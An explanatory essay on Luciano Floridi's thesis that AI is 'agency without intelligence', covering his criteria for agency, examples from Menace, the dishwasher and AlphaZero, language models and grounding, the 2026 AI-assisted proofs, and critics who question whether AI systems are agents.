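# Floridi's "agency without intelligence" as a way of understanding AI

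## What Floridi claims, shown on a dishwasher and on AlphaZero

"Agency without intelligence" is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's description of artificial intelligence (AI). Floridi thinks engineers have built systems that act, get results and improve with experience, all without understanding anything. This differs from the usual view that engineers have been trying since the 1950s to build intelligence into machines and have partly succeeded. The description matters for how one should read a chatbot's answers and for whether there is reason to fear machines that outthink their makers.

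Floridi founded the philosophy of information, which studies what information is and how it changes human life. He taught at Oxford before moving to Yale, where he directs the Digital Ethics Center. He is also a professor at the University of Bologna, according to *Luciano Floridi*, an interview from ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scholars in North America.

The thesis takes its name from Floridi's (2023) editorial *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, which discusses ChatGPT and other large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Floridi writes, "We have decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent." He says success no longer requires understanding, reflecting or grasping either. By "decoupling" he means separating two things that used to occur together. Digital technology had already decoupled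 location from presence. For example, someone on a video call can be present at a meeting in a city they have never visited.

### What makes something an agent

Floridi had worked out his notion of agency almost twenty years earlier with his Oxford colleague J. W. Sanders. They wanted to know whether software could do moral good or evil, and they needed a concept of an agent that left open whether the agent has a mind. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) proposed three criteria. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It is autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus. It is adaptable if it can change its "transition rules", the rules that take it from one state to the next. Anything that meets all three is an agent, and Floridi and Sanders accept that this includes animals and organisations as well as programs.

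An ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify as an agent because, although it responds to room temperature, it does nothing unprompted and never revises its rule. A hospital thermostat would qualify if it also followed the patients' condition, changed state unprompted and adjusted its own criteria for heating.

In 2023 Floridi contrasted ChatGPT with a sea wave. A wave makes a difference to the beach it hits, but it cannot learn to make another or a better one. ChatGPT can, and Floridi points out that reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program according to rewards, helped make it better than its predecessor GPT-3. He keeps "learn" in quotation marks, meaning that behaviour improves without implying that anything has come to understand more.

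The three criteria apply only at a given "level of abstraction", which is a set of observables: the features an observer has chosen to record, each with its range of possible values. Floridi gives the example of three people discussing an object without naming it. A collector says it has had one owner and stands in a garage when not in use, a hobby mechanic says the engine is not the original, and an economist says spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, and each describes it correctly at a different level. Floridi argues that this does not make everything relative, because some levels explain more than others for a given purpose, and one can compare rival descriptions at the same level.

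Whether a thing is an agent at all can depend on the choice of level. Floridi's example is Menace, a noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and described in 1961. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which Menace may have to move, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. The operator removes a bead for each move played after a loss, doubles those beads after a draw, and quadruples them after a win. After enough games, the losing moves have disappeared from the boxes and Menace no longer loses.

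Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and pick its moves unpredictably, but doesn't see it adapt. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, and at that level Menace meets all three criteria. Someone who can look into the boxes sees that the number of beads changes but the procedure for adding and removing them stays fixed, so at this level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. Floridi accepts this result. Most people who use software cannot read its code, so the tournament view is the natural one for them.

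Calling AI a form of agency therefore describes it as its users encounter it, and a programmer who can see the whole mechanism could consistently deny that it is an agent. Agency without intelligence is also not new in kind, since Menace had it in 1961. When Floridi calls the agency of ChatGPT a form "never seen before", the novelty must be in how much such systems now achieve.

### What "intelligence" covers

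Floridi uses "intelligence" to mean thinking, reasoning, understanding and grasping meaning, as opposed to getting a task done. He does not limit it to humans, and remarks that parrots have an intelligence that no AI can match. In his view, language models have no intelligence because they work statistically on the formal structure of texts, whereas people work on what the texts mean. Public Seminar (2025), introducing a conversation with Floridi, described the contrast as solving a puzzle versus understanding it.

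Floridi offers no test for whether a system is intelligent. He doubts that intelligence could be defined for all purposes, and credits Alan Turing with avoiding the problem by asking only how a machine performs in a typed conversation. Once the level of abstraction is fixed, anyone can check a system against Floridi's three criteria for agency, but there is no comparable way to check that it lacks intelligence. A better exam result would not provide one, because Floridi can count it as another success achieved without intelligence.

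Floridi often claims both that a machine need not be intelligent to succeed at a task and that present AI systems have no intelligence. The second claim is stronger, and the 2004 criteria for agency don't support it, because Floridi and Sanders deliberately set aside the question of whether artificial agents have mental states. The two cases that follow, a dishwasher and a chess program, are mainly evidence for the first claim.

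### The dishwasher and its box

The founding document of AI research, a 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, set the aim of getting machines to do things that people would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving". In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, Floridi (2019) emphasizes the "if". He argues that a machine can meet this definition without being intelligent or thinking, because the definition concerns what people would say about a human. A dishwasher may clean plates better than Floridi does, but it cleans them differently and needs no intelligence to do it.

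A person at the sink notices which plate is still greasy and holds a wine glass differently from a frying pan. A machine that washed dishes the same way would have to be a remarkable robot. Engineers instead built the dishwasher, a waterproof box in which a few simple operations are enough. In industrial robotics, a robot's "envelope" is the three-dimensional space within which it can work successfully. Floridi adapts the term, using "enveloping" to mean rebuilding an environment around a machine's abilities so that the machine can succeed there. Amazon's robotic shelves, for example, depend on a warehouse that Amazon designed for robots. A driverless shuttle could run at an airport, where people control nearly everything that moves, well before a driverless school bus could run in Floridi's village, where it would have to cope with snow and missing signals. Floridi describes a trade-off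 in which more capable machines need less enveloping.

A dishwasher is not an agent by the 2004 criteria, because it never changes its own programme. It therefore illustrates only the "without intelligence" half of the thesis. Human intelligence is still involved, since somebody had to think of the box, and Floridi says the future of AI depends on human ingenuity in design.

Enveloping turns difficult tasks into complex ones. Floridi calls a task complex if it takes a lot of computation, measured in steps and memory, and difficult if it takes a lot of skill. Complexity can be measured exactly by counting the steps a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, needs for the task. Difficulty has no such unit, so Floridi borrows the distinction between gross and fine motor skills from research on human development, and he admits that his scale needs some stipulation. He classifies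 his examples as follows.

| Task | Computation (complexity) | Skill (difficulty) |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on a light | low | low |
| Tying shoelaces | low | high |
| Washing dishes | high | low |
| Ironing shirts | high | high |
| Playing football | low | high |
| Playing chess | high | low |

Machines cope well with complexity and badly with difficulty, so AI can be made to succeed by translating difficult tasks into complex ones. In 2017, for example, the head of Adidas, Kasper Rorsted, complained that no technology existed for putting laces into shoes. Nike had already avoided the problem with a 2016 shoe that uses a sensor, a motor and cables to adjust the fit, so there is nothing to tie. Floridi expected a similar solution for ironing. A team in Madrid had built TEO, a 1.8-metre-tall robot that irons shirts more or less as people do, but he thought box-like machines that take in wrinkled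 clothes and put out ironed ones were more likely to succeed.

Floridi rates chess as easy because a beginner can learn the rules in a few minutes, yet playing it well takes people years. His scale of difficulty measures manual skill and leaves out judgement, so a grandmaster's judgement, whatever it consists of, is counted as computation. This hardly matters for a dishwasher, but for chess it assumes that computation can replace judgement, and the evidence for that has to come from the chess programs themselves.

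### AlphaZero

The rules of chess are also what Floridi calls constitutive, meaning that they create all the permitted moves. Before the rules existed, there was no such thing as moving a bishop. The rules of football are constraining. People could kick a ball about before anyone regulated it, and the rules only make some of what players do illegal. Massimo Durante, a contributor to the Syndicate symposium on Floridi's work, adds that if a knight is missing from the set, a player can put a cork on the board and declare it the knight, since a chess piece is nothing more than what the rules let it do. A footballer, by contrast, has a body and intentions, and the rules leave most of what happens on the pitch open.

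The difference matters because constitutive rules can replace experience. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, drew on a database of games by grandmasters. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, had no such help. Floridi uses it as his main example of what a machine can do with rules alone, and the process runs like this:

1. The programmers give AlphaZero the rules of chess and no games. The rules are enough to generate every legal move in every position.
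2. AlphaZero plays against itself. At first it plays badly, because it has nothing to tell good moves from bad ones.
3. Each game ends in a result, and the program adjusts its estimates of moves and positions in the light of it. The finished games are its training data. Floridi calls such data synthetic, because the system has made them itself, and contrasts them with historical data, which somebody has recorded from the world.
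4. The improved program plays further games, which are better material to learn from, and the cycle repeats.

After nine hours and 44 million games, or about 1,360 games a second, AlphaZero was the best chess player in the world. For comparison, Floridi cites a 2018 reference collection of about 6.3 million games from the whole history of chess. The same method took twelve hours for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and thirteen days for Go.

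AlphaZero's training is in outline the same as Menace's, without the matchboxes and with vastly more games. AlphaZero therefore illustrates both halves of the thesis, which the dishwasher could not. It responds to an opponent's moves, changes state as it calculates, and during training changes the rules by which it chooses moves. Whether an observer sees that adaptation again depends on the level of abstraction. Someone who watches the finished program play only one match will see none, like someone who watches Menace play a single game.

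Floridi observes that the chess app on his phone need not be intelligent to beat him, and he sees AlphaZero as the same case on a larger scale. No one put knowledge of strategy into its training, and at no step did the program have to know what a game is. But its games reminded the people who know them best of a mind. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of them with Natasha Regan, compared the experience to finding the secret notebooks of a great player of the past. Someone who thinks that understanding chess is just the ability to find strong new plans will say that AlphaZero acquired understanding in its nine hours of training. The training history explains how AlphaZero mastered chess, but it does not by itself rule out that view. To rule it out, Floridi needs his further premise that understanding is something other than performance, however good.

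### Two conditions for becoming the best player

Floridi concludes from AlphaZero that AI will excel where a process can be turned into a game, in the broad sense of a formal interaction with rules and a goal, and where that game can be turned into one with constitutive rules. He argues that AI can then generate all its own data and become the best "player" on the planet. Floridi calls turning a process into a game "ludifying" and treats it as a case of enveloping, so the chessboard plays the same role for AlphaZero as the waterproof box does for the dishwasher.

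In 2019 Floridi wrote that AI will reach this position "when" the two conditions hold. The 2023 version of the sentence, which Durante quotes in Syndicate, begins with "Only when", which makes the conditions necessary as well as sufficient.

Floridi's medical examples show that even the stricter version is not a limit on what AI can do. Nobody knows the exact "rules" by which brain tumours develop, and perhaps nobody ever will, so a program cannot generate its own data about them as AlphaZero did by playing chess against itself. It must learn from recorded scans, but it can still outperform experts. DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London trained a system on only 14,884 eye scans, and its referral recommendations equalled or surpassed those of specialists. In intermediate cases, a program uses historical data to produce new, hybrid data. The two conditions identify where AI can learn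 as AlphaZero did, without any record of the world. Floridi would welcome mathematical proofs that whole classes of processes cannot become games, because they would show the limits of this approach.

Much of the world does not yet meet the conditions, which gives people a motive to rebuild it. In his reply to Durante in Syndicate, Floridi wrote that digital technologies exert a "relentless pressure" to turn natural environments into artificial ones. He worries there particularly about politics, where citizens could live under constitutive rules that they don't perceive or understand and never meaningfully consented to.

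### From 2004 to 2026

Floridi developed the thesis in stages. In 2004 Floridi and Sanders argued that something can be an agent whether or not it has a mind. By 2019 Floridi was describing AI as a "reservoir of smart agency on tap" that solves problems without needing intelligence to succeed. *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi 2020) introduced the image he has kept using, of AI as a divorce between agency and intelligence rather than a marriage of engineering with something like biological intelligence. The editorial on ChatGPT followed in March 2023, and later that year he based a book on the idea, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Floridi 2023). Its first part traces the "unprecedented divorce" through the past, present and foreseeable future of AI, and its second examines the ethical consequences. A further book, *Artificial Agency*, is to follow.

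Over these years Floridi firmly answered the question of mind, which the 2004 paper had left open. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the announcement of a lecture by Floridi, describes systems that act effectively "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". It proposes that people stop debating whether AI "really" thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are. Floridi still held this view in September 2026, when he told the Argentine newspaper *Perfil* that AI acts and produces effects but comprehends nothing (Fontevecchia, 2026, *Luciano Floridi*).

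## ChatGPT, the proofs of 2026 and whether language models understand

Chess moves are not about anything outside the game, so it is fairly easy to accept that AlphaZero wins without understanding. But readers take a language model's answers as claims about the world. In 2023 Floridi could argue that ChatGPT understood none of its answers simply by pointing to mistakes that nobody who understood the question would make.

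### Laura's mother's only daughter

Floridi asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. The answer, Laura, is in the question, but ChatGPT missed it. Floridi called the reply "kindly idiotic" and blamed the model's purely statistical handling of text. In his other examples from the same period, language models invented references when they had no answer, failed at trivial inferences and struggled with simple mathematics. Google's chatbot Bard also gave incorrect information in a demonstration, which cost the company more than $100 billion in stock-market value.

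All of this evidence comes from models of early 2023. Floridi knew it would become outdated, and compared most such errors to zero-day exploits, security holes that programmers fix once they learn of them. Current models answer the Laura question correctly, which proves little by itself because they may have learned from text that discusses the published question. But they also handle far longer chains of inference.

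The editorial's account of how the models work does not depend on particular errors. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", by which they meant that the models stitch together pieces of language by probability, without reference to meaning. Floridi finds the comparison only partly helpful, mainly because language models restructure their material into new texts. He prefers to compare them to a search engine's autocomplete, or to a lazy student who takes a little from each of a dozen references the teacher suggested and hands in an essay that is coherent but adds nothing.

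"Autocomplete" accurately describes one stage of building a model. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. They then retrain it on examples of good answers and on human preferences, as Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Products also connect it to databases and other tools, and feed the results back into its next input. Lin objects that people use the training objective to infer what the finished system can do. The lazy student is a riskier comparison for Floridi, because "adds nothing" is a claim about the output, which better output can refute.

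### The Turing test

Floridi treats the Turing test much as he treats the Laura question. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Floridi has said that a machine must pass to count as intelligent, but that passing doesn't prove it is. In early 2023 he thought failure was obvious, writing "Forget passing the Turing Test" after the Laura example.

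Two years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) reported the opposite in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They ran the three-party version of the test on two groups of participants. Each judge held two five-minute conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a program, and then chose which one they thought was human. Judges who could not tell the difference would choose the program as the human half the time.

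| Program | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a humanlike character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to play the same character | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character to play | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 more often than the real people it competed with. Without a character to play, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program, so the judges were probably responding to manner as much as to ability. This supports Floridi's refusal to treat a pass as proof of intelligence. But he does consider passing a necessary condition for intelligence, and machines have now met it, at least for five-minute conversations, so he can no longer cite the test as one they fail.

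By 2025 Floridi was relying on a different argument. In his conversation with Public Seminar, he imagined a person and a machine on opposite sides of a transparent screen, assembling a million-piece jigsaw puzzle. The person sees Raphael's *School of Athens* take shape and assumes that whoever is placing the pieces knows which ones are sky. On the machine's side every piece is white, and the machine fits the pieces together by shape alone, through millions of computational steps. Floridi credits the idea behind this to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that computers are "syntactic engines" that combine symbols according to their form, without access to their meaning.

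Floridi adds that we can learn nothing about the process from the finished product. But then he needs separate evidence that the pieces really are white, which he only assumes in the image.

### The proofs of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up" and reach infinite speed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without an outside force, which Terence Tao (2026) discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes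 singularity*.

On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's model Claude found the proof with his help. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Il Post's *Cosa cambia se i grandi problemi matematici li risolve l’AI* (2026) notes that some people see such successes more as the end of an era than the beginning of one.

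Floridi's account predicts that AI will succeed in formal mathematics, which has constitutive rules, as chess does. The axioms and rules of inference create every permitted step, and a checker can confirm that a proof has reached its goal. A program can therefore produce attempts and learn from the checker's results, as AlphaZero learned from its own games. But every game of chess ends with a result, whereas someone can take legal steps in mathematics forever without getting closer to a theorem. Language models also start from a great deal of human mathematics, while AlphaZero started without any human games. The account explains why mathematics suits machines, but it gives no reason to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 rather than 2060, and it does not explain how a system chooses a promising line of attack.

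The proofs are harder to reconcile with the editorial's statement that language models "do not think, reason or understand". In an ordinary sense, to reason is to work out what follows from what, and a Lean proof is a complete record that somebody or something has done this correctly. Finding the steps that prove an open conjecture is what people have always meant by mathematical reasoning, unlike the routine checking of given steps that Lean does, which nobody calls reasoning. Floridi can still insist that real reasoning requires a grasp of what the steps mean, but then "does not reason" adds nothing to "does not understand", and no theorem could be evidence against either claim.

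The proofs also make it harder to say, as Floridi does, that people give meaning to a model's output when they read it, because nobody could have read 17 million lines overnight. People had to check that the formal statement at the top matches Riemann's conjecture, since Lean only certifies that the statement follows from the axioms. But nobody had to interpret the steps in between to establish that the proof works. Floridi would probably regard this as an extreme case of syntax doing what people thought required understanding.

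Floridi has not changed his mind since. The introduction to an interview in *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, 2026), published in early December, reports that he finds the change AI represents "surprising" but insists that people should not call it intelligence.

### Borrowed meaning

The most developed version of Floridi's case is about the symbol grounding problem and does not depend on models making mistakes. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad formulated this problem in 1990 as the question of how a system's symbols can be about things in the world, and not only about other symbols. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the problem without solving it. People have already connected words to things by seeing, handling and discussing them, and a model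 trained on what those people wrote can use these connections without making any of its own.

Floridi and colleagues express this using category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the arrows between them. They compare two routes from a question to an answer. Both start from a human situation *h*, meaning a person with a question, some background knowledge and a goal.

On the human route, the person consults and interprets texts that other people have written. The propositions that a "suitably idealised human" could draw from reliable content form the set P_human(h). On the model route, the person types a prompt, software converts it into tokens, and a trained model produces more tokens. Someone then has to read this output as a claim about the world, and the propositions they read in it form the set P_AI(h).

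The model's answer is sound if every proposition in P_AI(h) is also in P_human(h), written P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h). If at least one is missing from P_human(h), the answer contains a hallucination, written P_AI(h) ⊈ P_human(h). In the paper's example, Alice asks for the primary inputs of photosynthesis, and P_human(h) is {light, carbon dioxide, water}.

| Model's answer | P_AI(h) | Inside P_human(h)? | Verdict |
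|---|---|---|---|
| "Light and carbon dioxide" | {light, carbon dioxide} | yes | sound, though incomplete |
| "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" | {light, carbon dioxide, soil} | no | hallucination |
| A refusal to answer | empty set | yes | sound |

The definition measures agreement with a human benchmark, not truth, so a model can repeat an error in the reliable content without hallucinating, and a true answer can be a hallucination. When a customer asked the support chatbot of Klarna, a payments company, for help with Python code, the chatbot answered correctly. Floridi and colleagues still count the answer as a failure because nothing in Klarna's customer-service material supported it.

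They also describe a stricter standard for ambiguous prompts. Someone who asks for the capital of Georgia may mean the country or the American state. A model that cannot tell which should give only answers that belong to the human set in both cases. No answer does, so the safe response is to say nothing.

The argument about meaning rests on an arrow that appears on only one side of the diagram. The arrow links people's situation directly to the world, and the paper calls it experience. The model has no such link. It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, but it has no link to the city itself. The paper argues that "inheritance is not possession". Even when all the model's answers are sound, their meaning comes from the people who wrote the training texts and from the reader.

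Floridi and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are part of the design and that engineers can manage them but never eliminate them. Their formal definition does not establish this, because a model that refused every question would always be sound, and a more useful one might learn to refuse whenever it would otherwise be wrong. The conclusion rests on the further claim that a model without access to the world cannot tell a plausible sentence from a true one. That is at least arguable for questions about the Eiffel Tower, but in formal mathematics a model can use the proof checker Lean to test whether its proof is valid.

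### Is a correct new theorem a hallucination?

Suppose a mathematician had asked Claude in October 2026 whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and Claude had given a correct proof. Whether P_human(h) contained that answer depends on how idealised the human is.

If the human is a real expert with a good library, the answer falls outside the set, since no expert had derived it from the existing literature in 167 years. The proof would then count as a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues do allow for true hallucinations, but they mean accidental truths that lack any warrant, whereas a checked proof carries its own warrant. The verdict would also have changed a month later, when the proof entered the literature, even though Claude's answer was the same.

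Alternatively, the human might be idealised as someone who sees everything that follows from the texts. The proof is then sound, because the theorem follows from axioms that people wrote down long ago. But the same is true of every other theorem provable from those axioms, including those that no person will ever find. "Contained in human content" then no longer means that a human had the idea, so calling the result borrowed is misleading. The grounding argument strictly requires only that the symbols be borrowed, which they may still be even though the discovery is not.

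The paper's definition of a proposition, as the set of possible worlds in which it holds, also creates a technical problem. Mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, so the Riemann hypothesis, if true, is the same proposition as "2 + 2 = 4". Anyone who can draw one from a textbook already has the other in their set. This is a familiar weakness of possible-worlds accounts of meaning, and the photosynthesis example avoids it because facts about plants could have been otherwise. Floridi and colleagues could adopt a finer definition, but they would then have to say how much their idealised human can work out.

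### The case that models do understand something

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two prominent AI researchers, take nearly the opposite view to Floridi's. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, contrasts the two positions and quotes their prediction that today's most advanced language models "will be recognized as the first true examples of artificial general intelligence". They point out that these models cover many topics, tasks and languages, process images and sound as well as text, can control robotic devices and have advanced learning abilities. List thinks AI should be defined by the capacities a system achieves, regardless of the technology used.

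Floridi can accept every item on that list, because he denies only that the capacities amount to understanding. Critics who want to challenge him on this point need either a theory of meaning on which models count as understanding, or evidence about what happens inside the models.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and that language models have internal states related in much the same way. Floridi and colleagues grant that models have systematic internal relations, but reply that in people these relations rest on bodily experience and on social practices, in which speakers can demand reasons from one another and hold each other responsible.

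This reply is weakest for mathematics. Nobody has seen or touched a zero of the Riemann zeta function, the object the Riemann hypothesis is about. The philosopher Guy Dove has argued that much human thought about abstract matters depends on language more than on the senses. Floridi and colleagues answer that human abstraction still starts from a body, which models lack. That may be true of how people learn mathematics, but it does not show that understanding a proof requires having started from a body. Their social criterion fits mathematics better, because a mathematician who publishes a proof takes responsibility for it and can lose a reputation over it, and Claude cannot.

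Research on the inside of models bears on the analogy of the white puzzle pieces. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its outputs. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated internal features representing Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model planned ahead when writing a rhyming couplet. Candidates for the final word, such as "rabbit", were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

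These experiments show that predicting the next word can involve drawing intermediate conclusions and working toward a target several words ahead. Describing the process as "autocomplete" leaves out both. The experiments do not show that the Texas feature is about Texas in the way a person's thoughts can be, so they are stronger evidence against the claim that language models do not reason than against the claim that they do not understand.

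Wu and colleagues (2025) addressed the grounding question more directly. According to Floridi and colleagues, the study separated tokens that describe a scene from tokens in the accompanying speech. The model predicted the right word better when the scene matched, by more than word statistics alone would explain. The researchers traced this effect to particular components in the middle layers, and disabling some of them made predictions worse. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière likewise argue that some internal states may refer to things in the world, because training with human feedback gives those states the function of tracking them.

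Floridi and colleagues reply to both that the scenes were themselves representations people had made, so the model connected one set of human symbols with another, and any reference it achieves depends on human work. They extend this to cameras and robots, which in their view process digital representations of sensor data and lack experience of the world. A critic can respond that human brains also receive signals from the eyes, not the objects themselves, and that most people know Paris is the capital of France only because someone told them. Floridi and colleagues accept that such testimony gives a person a real connection to Paris, because the person has other experience to interpret it with. They concede that philosophers still dispute whether a machine with rich enough senses and movement could ground its own symbols.

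## The octopus arm and whether AI systems are agents

An octopus has about three-fifths of its nervous system in its arms. An arm can feel and taste what it touches, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after it is severed. Experiments by Richter and colleagues in 2015 indicated that nerves in the arm, not the brain, determine where the arm bends to bring food to the mouth. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca uses these findings to object to the "agency" half of Floridi's thesis.

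He argues that the arm meets all three of Floridi's criteria. It is interactive, because it distinguishes food from other objects and handles them differently. It is autonomous, because it can move without instructions from the brain. It is adaptable, because it stores patterns of movement that are probably learned and varies them to suit the task. But people say that the octopus fetched its food, not that its arm did. If the arm meets the criteria and is still not an agent, then meeting them does not make an AI system an agent either.

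To explain why the arm is not an agent, Figà-Talamanca imagines a severed arm that grasps a piece of food and bends exactly as it did when attached, with the same nerves firing, but with no mouth to bring the food to. An observer could say the arm is inspecting the food or just twitching, and nothing in the arm would make either description the right one. The movement counts as fetching only because of its role in the life of the whole animal. A system has what he calls functional unity if it both generates its own goals and pursues them. The arm lacks it because its goals come from the brain, which cannot pursue them alone.

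Figà-Talamanca thinks AI systems are like the octopus arm. The software in a self-driving car may change the route on its own to avoid an obstacle, but it is "driving" only because a person wanted to go somewhere. Without that person, it is just calculating routes. He prefers to call such systems "responsive and contested scaffolds". A scaffold is something people build into their surroundings to help them think or act. These scaffolds are responsive because they change their behaviour partly by themselves, and contested because it is often unclear whose action the result is.

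The arm may not meet the criteria. In the 2004 paper, autonomy means changing state without a stimulus, but most of the evidence shows only that the arm can act independently of the brain. A severed arm that recoils from a touch is still responding to a stimulus. Floridi could also accept that the arm is an agent at one level of abstraction and the octopus at another, much as he and Sanders accept that both organisations and the people in them are agents. Figà-Talamanca responds to such arguments that a concept stretched this far loses its original meaning, and that a new kind of thing should have its own word.

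The argument about interpretation is also weaker for newer systems than for a car's navigation system. Someone who watched a coding agent run tests, find the one that failed and edit the faulty line would know it was repairing a bug, even without seeing the user's request. Only the objection's point about goals remains, because the agent did not decide that the program was worth repairing.

### Stricter accounts of agency

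Much of the philosophy of action also sets a stricter standard for agency than Floridi does. As Wong explains in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), most theories hold that to act is to do something for a reason, and that having reasons requires some understanding. If so, "agency without intelligence" is a contradiction. To avoid it, Floridi needs a notion of agency that doesn't require reasons. The philosopher Tyler Burge offers one, having argued that even some single-celled organisms act, in a primitive sense, when the whole organism coordinates its behaviour. The dispute is over what such a notion should include.

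In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), van Lier objects that Floridi's notion of agency includes too much. Floridi and Sanders first describe an agent very broadly, as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and they accept that a person does not differ from an earthquake on this description. Van Lier replies that the word "cause" or "force" would then work just as well as "agent". This objection does not apply to the three criteria that Floridi and Sanders add to the broad description. Those criteria exclude earthquakes, because an earthquake does not revise the rules of its own behaviour.

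Drawing on the philosopher Helen Steward, van Lier instead proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, but it is up to the animal when to eat and which way to go to find food. Its behaviour follows stable patterns, formed by its nature, history and surroundings, but it can always depart from them. Chance isn't enough to make something an agent, since the result of a throw is not up to the dice, so language models don't qualify merely because they combine stable probabilities with an element of chance. Van Lier leaves open whether they are agents and asks, among other things, whether a model can choose not to respond.

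Van Lier also denies that language models are intelligence-free in Floridi's sense. A model produces a meaningful text only together with a user, who has to find the right prompt and judge the result. The agent is therefore the pair, and the user supplies the intelligence. This fairly described how people used ChatGPT in 2023. It fits the proofs of 2026 less well, because people still chose the problems but supplied much less of the judgement along the way.

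Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, ask for more than either of these critics. They use three conditions that Barandiaran and other colleagues worked out in 2009 from what existing definitions of agency have in common. They argue that a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three, while a language model fully meets none:

1. **Individuality.** The bacterium produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. People build and maintain a language model, and it is not even obvious whether "the model" means the hardware, the stored numbers or the running process.
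2. **Normativity.** Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, because it can die. Engineers decide what counts as an error for a model, and nothing is at stake for the model if it makes one.
3. **Interactional asymmetry.** The bacterium is the source of its movements, whereas a model starts when a prompt arrives.

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that engineers have partly met the third condition. A model's output becomes part of its next input, and developers add memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and cooperation between several models. With these additions a model can redirect its own course, but they think it still lacks an identity and norms of its own. Better performance would not change this, since a model could complete any number of tasks without producing or sustaining itself.

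Instead, they call language models "interlocutor automata", or a "library-that-talks". People wrote the training texts with purposes in mind, so the model's output has the structure of purposeful speech even though the model has no purposes of its own. They also think Floridi has it backwards, and that language models are better described as "(collective) intelligence without agency", where the intelligence is that of the many people whose writing went into the training data. This agrees with Floridi's own view that models get their meaning from people, so the two sides differ mainly about which word to apply to the machine itself.

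Wong wants evidence from both architecture and behaviour when judging whether a system is an agent. Theories that start from the internal architecture of known agents tend to exclude anything built differently. Theories that start from behaviour include too much, because people readily see agency even in geometric shapes moving on a screen, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944. In ChatGPT's case, reinforcement learning gives some architectural support for ascribing goals, but Wong remained doubtful because the models did poorly on puzzles that test abstraction and nobody could explain which abilities produced their fluent conversation. The proofs of 2026 have weakened the first reason for doubt much more than the second.

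### Purposes imposed from outside

Figà-Talamanca, like Barandiaran and Almendros, ends up asking whether AI systems have goals of their own. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, makes this the main difference between AI agents and living ones. He grants that AI systems, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But at present people impose those purposes, while organisms have their own. He thinks AI systems lack purposes of their own even when they start pursuing goals that their makers did not intend.

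Shea thinks that a system doesn't have to be made of living matter to have its own purposes. He says AI systems could acquire them, and he sees "tiny hints" of this already. He adds that developers could instead build increasingly powerful tools while living things remain the only source of purposes.

Engineers could likewise work on Figà-Talamanca's functional unity. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) argues that a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better at keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour directed at a single purpose, and that designers can build or train this capacity. A system with this kind of unity might still serve someone else's purpose, so progress on unity would not by itself answer the question about goals.

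### Floridi's answer

Floridi replies that agency is "multiply realisable", meaning that things with quite different underlying structures can have it. Similarly, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, although they have no mechanism in common. Floridi defended this view of agency in a 2025 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*. The description here follows his book from the same year, *La differenza fondamentale* ("The Fundamental Difference"), and a review of it.

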